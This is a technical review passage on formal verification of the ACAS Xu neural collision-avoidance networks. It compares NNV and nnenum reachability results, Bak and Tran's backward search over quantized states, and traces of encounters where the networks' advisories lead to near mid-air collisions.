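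dρ/dt = (Δx Δx′ + Δy Δy′)/ρ

dθ/dt = (Δx Δy′ − Δy Δx′)/ρ² − u

dψ/dt = −u

where u is the ownship's turn rate. These equations are exact, but they make the problem larger and more nonlinear. The last three variables are also redundant, since the first six determine them. When the tool over-approximates all nine, its set can include distances that do not match the positions.

### Pairing each set with its advisory

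Manzanas Lopez and colleagues illustrate the cost of branching with an example in which every set can receive two advisories at every step.

A simple program would keep separate lists of sets and possible advisories, and combine every set with every advisory. If two sets have two possible advisories each, the list of advisories soon contains all five. From then on, the number of sets grows fivefold at each step, although most of these combinations never occur.

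The improved algorithm keeps each set with its own advisories, as Clavière and colleagues did with boxes. The number of sets then only doubles.

| Step | All combinations | Each set with its own advisories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 50 | 8 |
| 5 | 250 | 16 |
| 10 | 781,250 | 512 |

Pairing removes impossible combinations, but the number of sets still grows. At one step every two seconds, a 100-second encounter has 50 steps, and doubling the number of sets at each step would produce far too many to analyze. The analysis is feasible only if most sets receive a single advisory in most steps.

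### How nnenum handles the flight

At each step, Bak's tool nnenum first runs a fast over-approximation to check whether a set can receive more than one advisory. If it can, an exact analysis cuts the set into pieces that each receive only one. Smaller pieces are less likely to span another boundary between advisories later, so the number of cuts tends to fall. The tool also cuts a set when an angle passes ±π, where the network input jumps from one end of its range to the other.

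NNV, by contrast, needs the starting area divided before the analysis begins, so it has to use small pieces everywhere, even where the advisory never changes.

For the motion, nnenum uses the six original variables and then calculates ρ, θ and ψ from them. It simulates flights from within each set and fits a linear approximation to the results. This works well only if the set is small. For an intruder directly behind at 43,736 ft, a linear approximation of the distance is wrong by 285 ft at the edge of a set that extends 5,000 ft to either side, but by only 0.7 ft if the set extends 250 ft to either side.

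Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that this approximation is accurate because the computed sets look very similar to simulated flights. This similarity is good evidence that the error is small, but a strict proof would also need to bound the error and add it to each set.

### Results

Both tools found all ten scenarios safe. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per scenario and NNV took 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours. These averages differ by a factor of about 800, or just under three orders of magnitude, though Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe the difference as about four orders of magnitude.

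NNV had already improved considerably since the conference version of the study, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). In that version, it handled an uncertainty of only ±100 ft, and the researchers also moved each starting point forward to shortly before the first turn. For the intruder tail chase, NNV ran out of memory unless the uncertainty was in one direction only. The paper already reported nnenum results for the full ±5,000 by ±200 ft.

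For comparison, a computer could simulate about 520,000 flights in the time nnenum took for one scenario, or roughly one flight for every eight square feet of the starting area. Those simulations would test the area densely but would not amount to a proof.

In the right closing scenario, the ownship starts turning left after about 39 seconds, when the aircraft are about 26,500 ft apart. In the head-on scenario, it turns right after about 50 seconds, when the aircraft are about 60,000 ft apart and the intruder has only just come within the networks' range of 60,760 ft.

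The near-symmetry between left and right that Clavière and colleagues found in the networks does not hold for every encounter. When the ownship overtakes a slow intruder, it turns left only if it starts more than about 2,000 ft to the left of the intruder's line. If it starts 1,500 ft to the left, it turns right and has to cross that line.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also say the results improve on the box method, which had proved only about 75% of encounters from the front left and right safe. The two tests differ too much to credit the whole improvement to star sets. In the earlier test, the aircraft started only 8,000 ft apart and the encounters covered many headings, whereas most of the ten scenarios give the ownship 100 seconds to avoid a collision on a single known heading.

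### Where the two tools disagreed

The researchers also ran 1,000 random simulations of each scenario in both tools. The ownship's positions in the two tools agreed to within a millionth of a foot in seven scenarios and to within about 1 ft in the left abeam scenario. They differed much more in the other two scenarios.

| Scenario | Average sideways difference | Largest sideways difference |
|---|---|---|
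| Intruder tail chase | 243 ft | About 1,100 ft |
| Head-on | 72 ft | 271 ft |

In each case, the difference began at one step where the tools produced different advisories. In the head-on scenario, for example, nnenum produced only clear of conflict, while NNV's output also included some weak right commands. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that the tools' different solvers, or slight differences between their models, caused small numerical errors that accumulated.

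The starting angles may explain this more specifically. Only these two scenarios begin with an angle at the end of its range. In the tail chase θ is π, and in the head-on encounter ψ is π. A tiny rounding error can change π to −π, which is the same direction but the opposite end of the network's input range, so the network may choose a different advisory.

Both versions of the two encounters were safe, so the disagreement does not undermine the overall result. But it shows that a proof applies to one implementation of the loop, and that numerical details too small to matter in flight can change the advisory.

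### What ten proofs cover

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that they did not intend the ten scenarios to cover all possible encounters. Each starting area measures 10,000 by 400 ft, about one three-thousandth of the area within the networks' range, and is paired with only one combination of speeds and headings. Eight of the encounters begin with the intruder well within range, so the proofs do not cover what the networks would have done before that point.

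Except in the head-on case, the two aircraft's headings differ by at most 45 degrees. The researchers justify this with US altitude rules, which usually keep eastbound and westbound traffic at least 1,000 ft apart. But an aircraft flying just east of due north and one flying just east of due south both count as eastbound, so they can share an altitude. Collision avoidance also has to work when someone has broken these rules.

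The proofs cover only intruders flying in a straight line at the ownship's altitude, so they cover only five of the 45 networks. The two-second cycle is twice as long as in most of the other studies, so the ownship must hold each turn longer before it can correct course.

The two-second cycle also leaves longer gaps between checks. In the head-on scenario, the aircraft could be up to 1,200 ft closer between two checks than at either one. NNV can compute the motion between checks, and the study reports that the ownship always stayed well outside the NMAC distance, though it gives no minimum separations.

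Bak and Tran, two of the five researchers, later found unsafe encounters for the same networks. These encounters lie outside the ten scenarios, so they do not contradict the proofs.

The exact speeds and headings also made the problem much easier. All ownships that receive the same commands move the same distance in the same direction, so a set of positions keeps its shape and size until an advisory boundary cuts it. If the speed were uncertain by 10 ft/s, the possible positions would spread by 1,000 ft in 100 seconds. A one-degree uncertainty in heading would have a similar effect at 600 ft/s. The 2021 paper listed uncertainty in other variables as a next step, and *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, a later proposal, included wider ranges in a benchmark.

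## 2022: Searching backward from the collision

Earlier forward analyses of the prototype networks covered only one pair of speeds or ten chosen encounters. In the preprint *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu NNCS is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to cover every speed and heading at once. They rounded the encounter state to a grid before passing it to the networks and searched backward from the NMAC states. For ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, they proved that the rounded system is never in an NMAC at its once-per-second checks. The proof failed over the full range of speeds because the search found encounters that also lead to an NMAC with the original networks, without rounding.

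### Running the network instead of analysing it

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, had proposed rounding as a way to check open-loop properties. They put a rounding step q in front of a network f, so that the controller computes

f_q(x) = f(q(x))

where q(x) is the grid point nearest to x. This controller never passes anything but grid points to the network. An analyst can therefore check it by running the network on each of them, without reasoning about the ReLUs at all.

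The grid must be small enough to enumerate, which limits the method to networks with few inputs. Jia and Rinard used the grid of the HorizontalCAS table, extended to several speeds. It has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, for a total of 860,672 points. They trained two networks of their own on this table because the prototype's developers could not release its training data for regulatory reasons. The smaller network has five hidden layers of 50 units, and the larger one has seven layers of 100.

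| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Running the 60 grid points within that property's range | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Running all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal used several processor cores, while the enumeration used only one. A run over the whole grid gives the analyst every score the rounded controller can produce, and any number of open-loop properties can then be checked against those scores.

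The comparison is inexact because ReluVal's result holds for every input to the original network, whereas the enumeration covers only the rounded one. Jia and Rinard argue that rounding does little harm, because it is equivalent to reading the nearest entry of a table, which had worked well in simulated encounters. Lookups in the early ACAS Xu table also used the nearest entry, according to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues.

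Enumeration also accounts for the small rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which many verifiers ignore, because it runs the same software that will fly and uses the scores that software produces.

For a given range of inputs, the analyst must list every point that an input in the range rounds to, including points just outside the range. Jia and Rinard define the list this way, but the 60 points they ran all lie inside the range. Their property allows directions down to −0.40 rad, and a direction of −0.40 rad rounds to −0.471 rad, which the 60 points do not include. The omission affects only a thin strip of inputs, but a gap of this kind would invalidate a closed-loop proof.

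### Rounding the state

Jia and Rinard round the network's inputs, which include the distance ρ and the angles θ and ψ. Bak and Tran instead round the intruder's relative x and y position, the ownship's heading and the two speeds, then compute the network inputs from the rounded values. This state quantization affects only what the controller receives, and the aircraft in the model still move continuously.

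Each grid point stands for a cell of states, and a given network gives the same advisory for every state in a cell. This helps closed-loop analysis, which has to split a set of encounters wherever the advisory changes. With a rounded state, the advisory can change only at the edges of cells, which are known in advance and are straight lines in position. If the controller rounded distance and direction instead, each cell would be a section of a ring, and linear constraints cannot represent its curved sides exactly.

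The effect of the rounding on the controller depends on the distance between the aircraft. The directions in Jia and Rinard's grid are 9 degrees apart, so neighbouring points are 7,850 ft apart at a distance of 50,000 ft but only 157 ft apart at 1,000 ft. Bak and Tran's squares are 250 or 500 ft wide at every distance, which makes them much finer than the grid at long range but coarser at 1,000 ft.

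### A turn as a linear system

The Dubins equations are nonlinear because the heading appears inside a sine and a cosine. Bak and Tran remove the heading and describe each aircraft by its position and its velocity components, v_x and v_y. A turn at a constant rate u rotates the velocity and leaves the speed unchanged:

dx/dt = v_x,  dy/dt = v_y

dv_x/dt = −u v_y,  dv_y/dt = u v_x

These equations are linear as long as u stays fixed, which it does between advisories. The two aircraft together have eight variables, and there is one matrix for each of the five turn rates. The exponential of that matrix gives the motion over one second, and reversing its sign gives the motion one second back. For the ownship, the earlier state is

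x⁻ = x − (sin u/u) v_x − ((1 − cos u)/u) v_y

y⁻ = y + ((1 − cos u)/u) v_x − (sin u/u) v_y

v_x⁻ = v_x cos u + v_y sin u

v_y⁻ = v_y cos u − v_x sin u

When u is zero, the aircraft moves back along a straight line. For strong left, u is 0.0524 rad/s, and the first equation becomes x⁻ = x − 0.9995 v_x − 0.0262 v_y.

In an earlier example, one second of strong left took an ownship from the origin to (599.7, 15.7) ft, where its heading was 3 degrees and its velocity was (599.2, 31.4) ft/s. From that state, the equations return it to the origin with a velocity of (600, 0) ft/s.

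Because the step is linear, it can be computed exactly for a whole flat-sided set of states. Bak and Tran store these sets as AH-polytopes, another name for star sets. The analysis does not need to bound a sine or fit an approximation, even when the speeds are uncertain. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* later recommended the same change of variables for this reason.

A range of speeds is slightly awkward to represent in this form because all velocities between 600 and 700 ft/s within 1.5 degrees of heading form a piece of a ring, which has two curved sides. Bak and Tran enclose this piece in a pentagon. At the highest speeds, the pentagon includes velocities about 0.1 ft/s outside the intended range, which adds up to about 10 ft after 100 seconds.

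### Why start from the collision

In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) explain that searching backward is hard mainly because a neural network generally has no inverse, since many inputs lead to the same output. They therefore enclose the earlier states in an over-approximation, and their refinements reduced its excess by up to 88%. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reported that no scalable algorithm yet solved the backward problem directly.

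ACAS Xu has only five advisories, so Bak and Tran can reverse the motion under each one and run the networks forward on the resulting earlier states, instead of inverting the networks.

A backward search starts from a much smaller region than a forward search, and it can prove safety in some cases where a forward search cannot. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on either side. A forward set that encloses both routes also covers the obstacle, so it cannot establish that the robot is safe. A backward search can, because the states that lead to the obstacle do not include the robot's starting position. Clavière and colleagues had the same problem in their forward analysis when they joined a box on the ownship's left to a box on its right.

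### Counting the collisions

The networks respond only to relative positions and headings, so Bak and Tran can rotate and shift any collision until the intruder is at the origin and flies due east. They then divide all possible collisions into partitions. In the first attempt, the grid had steps of 500 ft in position, 100 ft/s in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading:

| Quantity | Choices |
|---|---|
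| Ownship position within the NMAC circle | 4 squares |
| Ownship speed, 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 11 bands |
| Intruder speed, 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 bands |
| Ownship heading | 240 intervals |
| Advisory flown in the last second | 5 |
| Vertical motion | 2 cases |

There are 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions. In one vertical case, the aircraft stay at the same altitude and tau is always zero. In the other, tau is the number of seconds left before the collision.

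The heading step fits the advisories, which change the heading by 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, so a step back in time moves each heading interval exactly onto another one. This was not the case for weak turns in the HorizontalCAS grid.

### One second back

From each partition, the search repeats these steps:

1. Move the set back by one second with the matrix for the advisory that the ownship was flying.
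2. List every cell that the earlier set touches. Linear programming finds the smallest box around the set and then tests each cell in the box.
3. Choose one of the five advisories that may have come before. It determines, together with tau, which network was running.
4. Run that network on every cell in the list, and keep the cells where it gives the advisory from step 1.
5. If any of these cells lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, stop and report a path to a collision.
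6. If the network gave the right advisory in every cell, continue from the whole set. If it did so only in some, cut the set along the cell edges and continue from each piece that remains. If it did so in none, this branch ends.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other four earlier advisories.

In one partition, for example, the ownship is up to 500 ft east and up to 500 ft north of the intruder. The ownship flies almost due north (a heading of 90 to 91.5 degrees) at 600 to 700 ft/s and has just followed a weak left advisory for one second. The intruder flies east at 800 to 900 ft/s.

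One second earlier, the ownship's heading was between 88.5 and 90 degrees. It was 791 to 1,409 ft east of the intruder and 100 to 700 ft south of it. This set touches four squares. If the controller uses the midpoint of each cell, the network receives these distances and directions:

| Square, relative to the intruder | ρ | θ | Suppose the network gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 ft east, 0 to 500 ft south | 791 ft | 72° left | Weak left |
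| 500 to 1,000 ft east, 500 to 1,000 ft south | 1,061 ft | 46° left | Strong left |
| 1,000 to 1,500 ft east, 0 to 500 ft south | 1,275 ft | 79° left | Weak left |
| 1,000 to 1,500 ft east, 500 to 1,000 ft south | 1,458 ft | 60° left | Weak left |

If these outputs come from the network for COC, the search discards the second square and follows the other three backward. The ownship was flying COC before the weak left, so the search takes its next step back from each square along a straight line. It then tests the same four squares with the networks for the other four previous advisories.

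Each piece contains only the part of the set that lies in its square. It also preserves the relation between position and speed. In the example, a state 1,400 ft east of the intruder is possible only if the intruder flies at 891 ft/s or more, and this restriction carries over to every earlier step. The cell method of Julian and Kochenderfer loses such information every second because it marks the whole of each cell it touches.

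Cutting can leave more sets to follow than necessary, because each piece must be convex. In Bak and Tran's illustration, a set touches nine cells and one of them fails. Their program then follows eight pieces, although three larger ones could have covered the same states. Bak has continued this line of work in *CAREER*, a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding until 2028. Bak's 2024 poster for the project proposes storing non-convex sets as decision diagrams, which might make some of the cuts unnecessary, but it does not settle how to keep the diagrams small.

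In principle, a branch could continue forever. For example, if the ownship flew beside the intruder at the same speed and heading, and the network kept issuing COC there, each step back would lead to the same relative position. Bak and Tran saw no endless paths in practice. When every branch has ended without a collision path, no path of any length leads to an NMAC, so the proof has no time limit, whereas the forward analysis of Clavière and colleagues stopped after 20 seconds.

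### What a proof means for the original networks

The soundness theorem states that if the search finds no collision path from any partition, the rounded system is safe. To prove it, Bak and Tran assume the opposite, that some path leads from beyond sensor range to an NMAC, and follow it backward:

- The final state is in one of the partitions, because the partitions cover every NMAC state.
- The state one second earlier is in the set from step 1, because the motion is linear and the set includes every possible predecessor.
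- The cell that contains this state is in the list. The rounded controller ran the network on exactly this cell, so the network must give the required advisory and the search keeps the cell.
- The state is therefore in one of the sets from which the search continues, whether or not the search has made a cut.

The same argument applies to every earlier second, so the search would eventually have reached the start of the path and reported it. This contradicts the assumption.

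The third step fails for the original networks. Near an advisory boundary, the original network might give weak left at a state but COC at the midpoint of that state's cell. The search would then discard the cell and miss every trajectory that reaches a collision through that state. A proof for the rounded system therefore doesn't carry over to the original, however fine the grid.

It is easier to show that the original system is unsafe. If the search finds a path for the rounded system, the program picks a starting point well inside the set of candidates and simulates it with unrounded inputs. An NMAC in this simulation is a real counterexample within the model. If no NMAC occurs, the program halves the grid step for position, speed or heading, taking each in turn, and tries again.

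According to the completeness theorem, this procedure eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original system. The main case is a "robustly unsafe" system, in which all the states in some small ball of starting states receive the same advisories and end in an NMAC. Each advisory corresponds to an invertible matrix, so the whole sequence does too, and it maps the ball to an ellipsoid of collision states with nonzero volume. A fine enough grid has a partition that fits inside this ellipsoid. Following the advisories back from that partition leads into the ball, where any starting point gives a real collision.

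The published argument does not address the possibility that other sequences of advisories lead to the same partition. The search might report one of those sequences first, even if it is spurious. To be sure of finding the real collision, the program would have to examine every path into the partition.

If the collisions are not robust in this sense, Bak and Tran rely on the limited precision of 32-bit numbers. Once the grid is as fine as these numbers allow, rounding no longer changes anything. Searching the full range on such a grid is infeasible, but the program can save work by refining only the partitions that have failed.

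Although complete in this sense, the procedure does not always determine whether the original networks are safe. It may stop at a grid on which the rounded system is safe while the original has an undiscovered collision.

The simplest way to close this gap would be to put the rounded controller on the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest this might suit certification, because a controller with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. In Jia and Rinard's tests, rounding added about 2% to the running time. The matrices and linear programs in the backward search still have small numerical errors, so only the network part of such a proof would be free of numerical error.

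### What the search proved

Bak and Tran ran the search on a cloud server with 128 virtual processors.

| | Full range | Fast ownship | Speeds of the 2019 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownship speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | 200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 185 ft/s |
| Position step | 500 ft | 250 ft | 250 ft |
| Speed step | 100 ft/s | 50 ft/s | none |
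| Partitions | 1,267,200 | 3,686,400 | 38,400 |
| Result for the rounded system | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Time | Usually under a minute | About 32 minutes | 60.6 seconds |

After the full-range attempt failed, Bak and Tran noticed that many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. A slow aircraft gains little from turning. A ten-second strong left turn moves an ownship 2,560 ft to the side at 1,000 ft/s, but only 256 ft at 100 ft/s. They therefore restricted the ownship's speed to at least 1,000 ft/s and found no path to a collision from any of the 3.7 million partitions. The slowest partition took 63 seconds.

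This was the first guarantee for the prototype networks that allowed every intruder speed and every heading. However, it covers less than a fifth of the ownship's speed range, and the least typical part, since airliners cruise below 1,000 ft/s and most unmanned aircraft are slower still. The guarantee can't extend much below 1,000 ft/s, because for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was still safe when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude but not when they approached vertically.

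The last column repeats the speeds for which Julian and Kochenderfer had proved HorizontalCAS safe. If all 128 processors were busy for the full 60.6 seconds, Bak and Tran used about 2.2 CPU-hours, roughly a hundredth of what the older analysis took, and their networks were larger. But the older proof applies to networks without rounding and guarantees more than twice the 500 ft separation that the new proof guarantees at each check. It also allows an encounter to begin at any horizontal distance, provided the intruder is still 80 seconds away vertically, while Bak and Tran define every encounter as beginning beyond 60,760 ft.

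The method's speed depends on the small number of inputs. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* cautions that the method may not be as fast for controllers with more inputs.

### Between the checks

Because the proofs check positions only once a second, a fast intruder can cross the whole 1,000 ft wide NMAC zone between checks, and a slower one can cut through part of it. If w is the relative speed in ft/s and the relative path is straight, the closest approach that the checks can miss is

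√[500² − (w/2)²]

| Relative speed | Closest approach the checks can miss |
|---|---|
| 385 ft/s | 461 ft |
| 600 ft/s | 400 ft |
| 800 ft/s | 300 ft |
| 1,000 ft/s or more | 0 ft |

In the fixed-speed case, the relative speed is at most 385 ft/s, so any NMAC that the proof missed would be brief and would bring the aircraft no closer than about 461 ft.

The proof for a fast ownship has a much larger gap. When the headings differ by 90 degrees or more, the relative speed is at least 1,000 ft/s whatever the intruder's speed, so even a direct hit could occur between two checks.

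A missed collision of this kind would usually have a neighbour that the search detects. If two encounters have the same speeds, headings and advisories, a shift in the ownship's starting position shifts its position at every later check by the same amount. In the worst case, where the relative speed is 2,400 ft/s and the collision is exactly halfway between checks, a shift of just over 700 ft would put the ownship inside the zone at a check. Because the search covers all starting positions, it would find this second encounter. The gap can therefore hide a collision only if the advisories change somewhere within that shift. That is quite possible near an advisory boundary, so the proof still covers only whole seconds.

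Bak and Tran point to the standard remedy, conservative time discretization, which enlarges the initial set to cover the motion between checks. In a backward search, that set is the collision zone, which would grow to include every state from which the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other during the following second. For a relative speed of 2,400 ft/s, the circle would become an oblong 1,000 ft wide and 3,400 ft long, with about four times the area. Each partition already specifies the speeds and headings, so the program could calculate which way to stretch the circle. The extra computation looks manageable, but Bak and Tran did not do it, and the larger zone might contain states that a collision path does reach.

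### Encounters that fit neither vertical case

The two vertical cases leave out many ordinary encounters. Suppose an intruder descends towards the ownship's altitude at 25 ft/s. It takes eight seconds to pass through the band from 100 ft above the ownship to 100 ft below. Tau reaches zero when the intruder enters the band, then stays at zero. If the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally three seconds later, that is an NMAC, but neither case covers it, because tau was not zero throughout and the NMAC did not happen when tau first reached zero. The HorizontalCAS analysis included such encounters because it continued after tau reached zero.

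There is also a small discrepancy in the networks that the search used for vertical approaches. Bak and Tran list 50 seconds as one of the nine values of tau, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, and later Bak, list 40. One of Bak and Tran's published traces switches networks at 55 and 35 seconds, the midpoints between 50 and the values on either side of it. If 40 is correct, the model ran a neighbouring network whenever tau was between 31 and 35 or between 51 and 55 seconds. This doesn't affect the proofs for aircraft at the same altitude, but the proofs for vertical approaches would apply to a slightly different controller from the one the developers intended.

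## 2022: The unsafe encounters and what they show

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) includes second-by-second traces of four encounters that end in an NMAC. Bak and Tran found the starting states with their backward search and simulated the encounters with the original networks, under the same ideal conditions as in their proofs.

Based on their starting states, the aircraft in two of the encounters would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart if the ownship had never turned, so the advisories caused those NMACs.

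| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Distance at first turn | Closest approach with no turn | Distance at the NMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing intruder | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 59,661 ft | 493 ft | 309 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 54,540 ft | 4,257 ft | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 53,264 ft | 4,736 ft | 498.5 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 35,436 ft | 75 ft | 471 ft |

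The last column gives the distance at the once-a-second check where the NMAC appears. The fast ownship and its intruder also approach each other vertically, while the aircraft in each of the other three pairs fly at the same altitude.

### An immediate turn that still fails

The crossing intruder starts 62,001 ft away, 63 degrees to the ownship's left, and flies towards the ownship's right at about the speed of sound. Two seconds later it is within the networks' range, and they immediately command weak right. The command stays at weak right for 36 seconds, then switches between strong and weak right, and is strong right for the last ten seconds. The NMAC occurs 56 seconds after the first turn command.

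To find the closest approach without a turn, place the ownship at the origin, flying along the x axis. The intruder's position is then

x = 27,811.5 ft,  y = 55,413.6 ft

and its velocity relative to the ownship is

w_x = −533.18 ft/s,  w_y = −1,041.60 ft/s

The relative speed |w| is 1,170.1 ft/s. If neither aircraft turns, the closest approach is

|x w_y − y w_x| / |w| = 493 ft

This encounter is a near mid-air collision (NMAC) by only 7 ft. The ownship would cross the intruder's path about four seconds before the intruder reached the same point. The turn made the encounter more dangerous. In the trace, the aircraft come within about 200 ft of each other shortly before the check that records 309 ft.

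Bak and Tran attribute the failure to the slow ownship and the limited range of the networks. They suggest extending the range beyond 60,760 ft so that the turn can begin earlier. But the ownship flies about 7,900 ft in 56 seconds, more than 15 times the radius of the NMAC zone, so it has enough time to get out of the way if it turns differently.

When the first turn begins, the ownship is 6,209 ft from the line along which the intruder flies. A strong right turn has a radius of 2,682 ft. By the time the ownship has turned through 110.7 degrees and flies parallel to the intruder, it has moved closer to that line by

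2,682 × (1 − cos 110.7°) = 3,628 ft

which leaves 2,581 ft between them. The same calculation works for the other turns. In each case the ownship turns until it is parallel to the intruder's path, in either direction, and then flies straight.

| Advisory from the first turn onward | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 493 ft |
| Weak left | More than 2,700 ft |
| Strong left | More than 4,400 ft |
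| Strong right | More than 2,500 ft |
| Weak right, strengthened later (the networks' choice) | About 200 ft |

A weak right turn has twice the radius of a strong one, so the ownship would need 7,256 ft to turn parallel to the intruder's path. It has only 6,209 ft, so it crosses that path while still turning, just as the intruder arrives.

The networks could also have corrected the mistake much later. A strong right turn begun after 30 seconds of weak right, when the intruder was about 26,000 ft away, would still have kept the aircraft more than 500 ft apart. The networks first commanded a strong right turn after 36 seconds, which was too late. Less than half the present range would therefore have been enough for this encounter, and the choice of turn caused the failure.

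Bak and Tran also suggest a "do not turn" advisory, since "clear of conflict" leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre. That advisory would not have prevented this NMAC either, because flying straight leads to the 493 ft pass.

### A tail chase in which the advisories create the collision

Bak and Tran call the second encounter particularly concerning. The intruder starts 61,462 ft away, behind the ownship and slightly to its left, and flies almost ten times as fast. The ownship is already to the left of the intruder's path and moving further from it.

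With the ownship at the origin again, the intruder is at (−59,367, 15,910) ft, and its relative velocity is (937.74, −322.42) ft/s. The same formula gives a closest approach of 4,257 ft after about 62 seconds, so the encounter would have been safe without any action by the networks.

For the first seven seconds the networks issue clear of conflict. Then, with the intruder still 54,540 ft away and the ownship about 2,400 ft from the intruder's path, they command weak right, towards that path. About 11 seconds later the ownship is flying parallel to the path, about 2,600 ft to one side, and would have been safe if it had stopped turning there. Instead it keeps turning right, through a total of 88.5 degrees, and flies into the path almost at a right angle.

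There was plenty of time to stop turning. After 32 seconds, with the intruder 22,900 ft away, flying straight would still have kept the aircraft about 650 ft apart. The networks strengthen the turn to strong right seven seconds before the NMAC. The distance is 254 ft at the last check and falls to about 110 ft a fraction of a second later.

Bak and Tran use this encounter to criticise how the developers judged the system. The developers simulated many encounters with and without it and compared the number of NMACs. A system can do very well in this comparison and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

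### A fast ownship turned alongside the intruder

The rounded system was safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 ft/s or more, but the search found a collision at 964 ft/s. In that encounter, the intruder is 46 degrees to the left and crosses almost at a right angle at 1,198 ft/s. The two aircraft will be at the same altitude in 75 seconds.

Without a turn, the two aircraft would pass 4,736 ft apart after 39 seconds, 36 seconds before they lost vertical separation. They would be about 56,000 ft apart when they reached the same altitude.

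The networks command weak right when tau is 70 seconds and keep the ownship turning until the end. The turn brings its heading closer to the intruder's, so the crossing becomes a slow overtaking manoeuvre. The aircraft are less than 5,000 ft apart for the last 19 seconds. Their headings match when tau is nine seconds, and two seconds later the networks switch to strong right.

Bak and Tran suspected that the ownship could have avoided the collision by not turning right in the final seconds. The trace supports this. If the ownship had flown straight from the moment the networks commanded strong right, the aircraft would have been about 830 ft apart when they reached the same altitude, and never closer than about 640 ft.

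This encounter barely qualifies as an NMAC. The aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when tau reaches zero and are separating at about 270 ft/s, so they leave the NMAC zone within a hundredth of a second. The advisories are still a serious failure because they turned a separation of ten miles into one of 500 ft.

It is also the only one of the four encounters affected by whether the sixth value of tau is 50 or 40 seconds. The definition published with the networks gives 40, but Bak and Tran used 50, so their trace uses the wrong network in ten of its steps.

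The networks used just before and after these steps also commanded weak right, so the correct ones may well have done the same. But one second of clear of conflict instead of weak right would have shifted the ownship's final position by at least 700 ft. Because the NMAC has a margin of only 1.5 ft, confirming it requires a new simulation with the correct networks. The other three encounters are unaffected because tau is zero throughout.

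### A reversal 16 seconds before the collision

Bak and Tran also tried to prove the system safe for slow intruders, but the search found a collision with one flying at 390 ft/s, less than half the speed of the other three intruders. They describe the encounter as 159 seconds long, although the printed trace ends at step 158.

If neither aircraft turned, they would pass only 75 ft apart, so the ownship has to act. The networks issue "clear of conflict" for 55 seconds, then command "weak left" 76 seconds before the aircraft would meet. The turn continues for 86 seconds and brings the intruder almost directly behind the ownship, and then the networks reverse the turn.

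| Step | Distance | Direction to intruder (θ) | Intruder's relative heading (ψ) | Previous advisory | New advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5,410 ft | −177.9° | 0.0° | WL | WL |
| 141 | 5,131 ft | −179.3° | −1.5° | WL | WL |
| 142 | 4,852 ft | 179.4° | −3.0° | WL | SR |
| 143 | 4,573 ft | −177.4° | 0.0° | SR | SR |

Between steps 141 and 142, the direction to the intruder changes by only 1.3 degrees, but it crosses the line directly behind the ownship, where the network input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. At that moment the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the root cause of the NMAC.

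The reversal caused the unsafe encounter. The intruder would have passed about 700 ft away if the ownship had held the weak left turn, and about 300 ft away if the ownship had flown straight from step 142.

The evidence that the jump caused the reversal is weaker. The same jump occurs in the other three traces, and the advisory doesn't change in any of them. The intruder also moves from just right of the ownship's tail to just left of it, so even a controller without the jump might turn right, away from the intruder. That turn is wrong here because the intruder is crossing back to the right.

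An analyst could test the two explanations by running the network at step 142 twice, once with an input of 180 degrees and once with −180, leaving the other inputs unchanged. Both values describe the same direction, so if the advisories differed, the jump would be the cause. Bak and Tran's trace does not include this comparison.

The trace also shows why the mistake persists. One second after the reversal, both angles are almost the same as at step 140, when the network commanded weak left. But the previous advisory is now strong right, which selects a different network that continues the right turn. The designers' penalty for reversals probably made this reversal harder to undo.

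### What random simulation finds

Bak and Tran then tested whether ordinary simulation would have found such encounters. They simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in an early evaluation of the networks, but left out sensor noise. Each encounter began with the intruder just outside the networks' range, between 60,760 and 63,160 ft away, with angles and speeds chosen at random from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches at equal altitude and another 100 with a vertical approach, for 150 million encounters in each setting.

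At equal altitude, a batch contained 17.07 NMACs on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With a vertical approach, the average was 0.07, or about seven in all 150 million encounters. These NMACs are rarer partly because the aircraft must also come together horizontally just as they reach the same altitude.

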